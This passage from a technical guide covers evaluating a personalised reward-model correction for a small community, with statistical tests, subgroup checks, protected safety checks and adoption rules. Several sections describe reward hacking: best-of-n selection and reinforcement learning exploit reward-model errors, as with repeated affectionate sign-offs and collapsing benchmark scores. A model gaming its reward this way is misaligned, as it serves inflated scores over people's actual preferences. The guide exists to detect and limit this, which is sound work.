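If a model ranks a share p of n independent comparisons correctly, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that ranks 65% of 200 comparisons correctly, this is 3.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 72%. If 40 people supplied five comparisons each, with the correlation of 0.1 used earlier, the standard error rises to 4.0 points. A team that tested two models on separate sets of comparisons would need about 18,000 in each set for a one-point gap to equal two standard errors.

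Testing both models on the same comparisons is far more efficient than testing them on separate sets, because a lucky draw of easy pairs raises both scores. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) scored nine reward models on all the test comparisons from new PRISM participants, and on a smaller set with one comparison from each participant. All nine scored 3 to 13 points higher on the smaller set.

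Only the pairs on which exactly one of two models is right can show which model is better. Suppose the source model gets 63% of 200 comparisons right and the corrected model gets 70%. The corrected model alone is right on 24 pairs, the source model alone is right on 10, and they agree on the rest. McNemar's test assumes the models are equally good, so that each is equally likely to be the one that is right on any of these 34 pairs. Under that assumption, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 would occur 2.4% of the time. With a one-point gap, a split of 18 to 16, the probability would be 86%. The 7-point difference has a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 4.7 if each model had been tested on a separate set of 200 comparisons.

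McNemar's test treats the 34 pairs as independent, but several may come from the same person. The bootstrap over people allows for this:

1. From the 40 held-out people, draw 40 at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the comparisons of each person drawn, and calculate the difference in accuracy between the two models.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

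In the example, the corrected model leads by 14 pairs. If 14 people each contributed one of those pairs, the lower end of the interval is about 4 points. If three people contributed 12 of them, about 4% of the resamples leave out all three people, and the lower end is about 1 point. The same procedure works for log-loss. The interval is unreliable with only four or five people in the test set, and if everyone judged the same few prompts, it doesn't account for chance in which prompts the team chose.

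### What the correction has to beat

The corrected model has to beat both the unchanged source model and the pooled refit, and the pooled refit is usually harder to beat. Rezk and colleagues retrained seven personalised methods and a pooled model on PRISM. On the full test set, the pooled model scored 64.5% and the personalised ones scored between 49.1% and 62.7%. Personalisation did help on a version of TL;DR with simple either-or style preferences, where the pooled model scored 73.7%, LoRe 82.6% and PAL 87.0%.

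The third baseline is the small local-only model described earlier.

A much cruder baseline is also worth running, and it takes only a few minutes. *Personalized RewardBench* reports a classifier trained on five statistics, including the number of tokens and the average sentence length. It told chosen responses from rejected ones 62% to 65% of the time, about as well as some of the reward models on the same benchmark. This is presented as evidence that style alone cannot solve the task. For a small community it is more of a warning, because a correction that is no more accurate than a length rule may have learned little besides length.

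### Who inside the community benefits

If the correction raises accuracy from 60% to 70% for four fifths of the members and lowers it from 60% to 45% for the rest, overall accuracy still rises by 5 points. The team should therefore name the subgroups that matter in advance, such as women, younger members or a minority branch of the congregation, and run the paired comparison within each. The change in accuracy is more useful here than its level, because a subgroup whose members often disagree with one another will score low under any shared reward.

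Accuracy estimates for small subgroups are very imprecise. With forty comparisons from eight people, an estimated accuracy of 65% has a standard error of at least 7.5 percentage points. A team that needs a more precise estimate for such a group has to recruit more of its members than their share of the community, then weight their results back to that share when calculating overall accuracy.

The worst-served members may not belong to any group the team thought of. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) classifies someone as a minority user if the majority's choices match fewer than half of theirs. With only five comparisons per person, a rule like this would pick out many members by chance, as may have happened with Cai and colleagues' worst PRISM users.

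Measuring how much accuracy varies between members is safer. If a model were 65% accurate for every member, scores based on five comparisons each would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 21 points. If the observed standard deviation is 27, the standard deviation of members' true accuracy is about √(27² − 21²), or 17 points, and the model is much less accurate for some members than for others. Identifying those members requires more comparisons from the ones who scored lowest.

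A correction can also fit the most active raters at the expense of everyone else. In the earlier example, five people supply 40 comparisons each and twenty supply 5 each. If the model is right 75% of the time for the five and 55% for the others, its accuracy is 68% averaged over comparisons but only 59% averaged over people. The team should report both figures. It should also refit the correction with every person weighted equally, and again without the five most active raters. If either refit does better on the less active held-out members, the original correction fits the most active raters too closely.

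### What should not have changed

Local comparisons rarely cover dangerous requests, but a correction can still change how the model scores responses to them. Suppose a refusal scores 1.5 higher on directness than an answer that gives the dangerous help, and the two are otherwise equal in the three features of the business-plan example. The source model gives the refusal a 77% chance of being preferred. With the far community's weights, which are right for business advice, the chance falls to 26%, even though nobody in that community expressed a preference about dangerous requests.

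Dong and colleagues call such losses a personalisation tax. They compared eight methods on three datasets, two of them with synthetic users, and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a general benchmark. Scores on its safety and reasoning parts fell by up to 20%. Their models started from a general language model, so a penalised head that stays near a good source model may lose less.

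Before running the checks, the team should list what must stay the same. Factual accuracy, arithmetic and refusals of dangerous requests are obvious candidates. But community members may want some refusals to change, for example on questions about alcohol, so both they and the developer need to agree on the list.

These checks need no local comparisons, so the test sets can be large. If the corrected model still correctly ranks all 300 of a set of pairs that the source model ranked correctly, the true rate of newly introduced errors on such pairs is below about 1% with 95% confidence. When a language model writes the pairs, its style can reveal which response is meant to be preferred. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studied reward-model adapters trained on 1,000 pairs in which the harmful response was labelled as preferred. It warns against generating both responses in one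 call, because the model may deliberately write them to contrast with each other. The study's test pairs came from a different language model than its training pairs.

If a check fails, the team can add the affected pairs to the penalty on changed scores or leave the correction off for those topics.

### How selection exploits errors

Preference accuracy tests the reward model only on existing responses. In use, the model's scores determine which responses people see, so people are more likely to see those it scores too highly.

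Best-of-n selection generates n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. Suppose each predicted reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and the true reward and the error are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With 16 responses, the chosen one has a predicted reward 2.5 above average but a true reward only 1.25 above average, so half of the apparent gain is error.

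Independent errors waste effort, but systematic errors can make responses worse. Suppose members slightly dislike cheerful sign-offs, so each one should lower the reward by 0.2, but a few chance results have led the correction to raise it by 0.2 instead. Ordinary pairs rarely differ by more than one sign-off, so preference accuracy hardly suffers. But a response with ten sign-offs gains 2 points of reward even though members value it 2 points less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how a reward model can be accurate on average while optimisation concentrates on responses whose reward it greatly overestimates.

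*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a very similar case, in which a language model was trained partly on predicted "Love" reactions, which users had often given to affectionate goodbyes. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with a moderate weight on that reward and to 2.8% with an aggressive one. Only the aggressive version began repeating the word within a response.

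A theorem by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, limits how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. The gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

M is the number of comparisons, and σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses. K is the KL divergence of the optimised model from the original, which for best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to any one prompt, and it represents how well comparisons carry over between prompts. With 300 comparisons and p = 1%, the logarithm is 1.95, which matches the limit on K for best-of-18. Optimising harder than that cannot raise the bound, though it can still exploit errors. Ten times as many comparisons raise the logarithm only to 4.1.

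Nobody knows p for a real community, so best-of-18 is an illustration, not a recommended setting. The theorem also treats the rewards of different responses as independent, whereas a reward model generalises through shared features. It also ignores what the source model has already learned. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, rather than people, supplied up to 300,000 comparisons. The growth with the square root of the logarithm fitted those results closely, but the results are not evidence about 300 human judgements.

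### Whether accuracy predicts better responses

For general reward models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found a weak positive relationship between accuracy and the quality of the language model trained on the reward. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy. The reward rose steadily during training with both, but the performance of the language model trained with one of them collapsed.

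The evidence on personalised models is no more reassuring. Rezk and colleagues used guided decoding, which adds a reward to the language model's score for each possible next token, and measured whether the combined score ranked people's preferred responses higher. On TL;DR, ranking the reward models by this measure agreed only weakly with ranking them by their own accuracy, with a Kendall's τ between 0.08 and 0.31 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship).

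They then had the system write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared these with the researchers' own titles. The table shows results with a 7-billion-parameter language model. The win rate is how often a reward model scored the output it had guided above the unguided output.

| Guidance | Preference accuracy | Win rate by its own score | Word overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|---|
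| None | – | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 99.9% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 73.7% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0% | 96.3% | 41.1 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 48.4% | 37.6 |
| Similar examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

The pooled model scored its own output higher almost every time, but word overlap with the real titles rose by only half a point. LoRe's accuracy was 19 points lower, yet its titles were just as close to the real ones. Putting a few of the researcher's past choices in the prompt worked better than any reward model, so that is also worth trying if a team has a capable language model.

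The experiment supports only limited conclusions, partly because the rejected title in each pair belonged to a different paper on a similar topic. A reward model could often pick the right title by matching it to the abstract, without knowing the researcher's taste. Guided decoding also needs rewards for unfinished text, which most reward models have not learned to give. Best-of-n avoids that problem because it scores only finished text.

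*Personalized RewardBench* tests best-of-n with 16 candidates and a judge model that is told what each user wanted. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the responses was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 after reinforcement learning. The least accurate model came second on both measures. With only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so these results are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that benchmark accuracy predicts response quality.

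*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), which also studied individual users, reports a more encouraging result. On all nine datasets, its personalised ranking model chose better responses from 64 candidates than four general reward models did. The general models mostly chose worse responses as the number of candidates grew. Adaptation can therefore improve the responses people receive, but a team can't tell from accuracy alone whether it has.

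Reinforcement learning is a harsher test than best-of-n. In *Personalized RewardBench*, one reward model raised the average score from 0.136 to 0.179 when it chose among 16 responses. Training a language model on the same reward, with no penalty for moving away from the original model, lowered the score to 0.077. In Yuan and colleagues' work on cultural norms, choosing among 16 responses with a general reward model lowered the CultureForest score by less than 2 points, but training a 4-billion-parameter language model on that reward cut its score from 56.2 to 24.0. Badly formatted answers may explain part of the fall, since the researchers blame them for a small drop in another run. Training on their own cultural reward instead raised the score to 57.6.

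### Asking members to judge the results

The reward model cannot grade the responses it selected, and a general AI judge may favour the majority's taste. A team working with a current community can instead ask its members to judge the new responses. Bose and colleagues point out that researchers working from old datasets have no way to ask the original users.

For each of 150 prompts that members would really send, the team generates 16 responses and has the source model, the pooled refit and the corrected model each choose one. Members who supplied no training comparisons then compare two of the choices, shown in random order, without knowing which model picked each one. If both models chose the same response, the prompt needs no judgement, but the team counts it as a tie when estimating the overall benefit. If members prefer the corrected model's choice in 60% of 150 independent judgements,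 the result is about 2.4 standard errors from an even split. The team also applies the bootstrap over people here.

Repeating this with 4 and 64 candidates shows when selection starts to do harm. Only the members' judgements can reveal that point, because the predicted reward of the chosen response keeps rising with more candidates. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes an audit of how well a reward model's highest scores are calibrated, and this audit also requires independent checks of the responses' true quality.

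A team can reduce exploitation of the reward model's errors by fitting the correction on 20 bootstrap samples of community members and scoring each response by its average reward across the 20 fits minus the standard deviation. This penalises responses whose high score depends on a few members. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models which agree on ordinary test data often disagree once a system is optimised against one of them, and that combining several models reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. If the 20 corrections are output heads on the same base model, they also share that model's errors.

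### Adopt, collect more or keep the source model

The team can now apply the rule and the metric, either accuracy or log-loss, that it chose in advance. "Clear" means that the 95% interval for that metric, from the bootstrap over people, excludes zero.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Clear gain over the source model and the pooled refit, no named subgroup clearly worse off, protected checks hold, members prefer the selected responses | Adopt the correction, with no more candidates than the team tested |
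| Clear gain over the source model but no worthwhile gain over the pooled refit | Use the pooled refit, if it passes the same checks |
| A promising gain with an interval that includes zero, or a subgroup that may be losing | Collect more comparisons |
| Even the top of the interval is below the smallest gain worth having | Keep the source model |
| A protected check fails, or members prefer the source model's choices | Keep the source model until a repaired correction passes a new test |

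Passing with best-of-n does not clear the correction for reinforcement learning, which needs its own round of members' judgements on the trained model's responses.

If the team has to collect more comparisons, it can calculate how many it needs. For example, a gain of 3 points with a standard error of 2.9 on 200 comparisons is inconclusive. Halving the standard error takes about 800 comparisons in total, from four times as many people. The team should fix the total before collecting more, because a team that retests after every few new comparisons and stops when the confidence interval excludes zero will often adopt a useless correction.

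Keeping the source model is a safe default only where it gets most local comparisons right. If it gets most comparisons on a topic wrong and no correction has passed testing, the team should stop using reward scores to choose responses on that topic.
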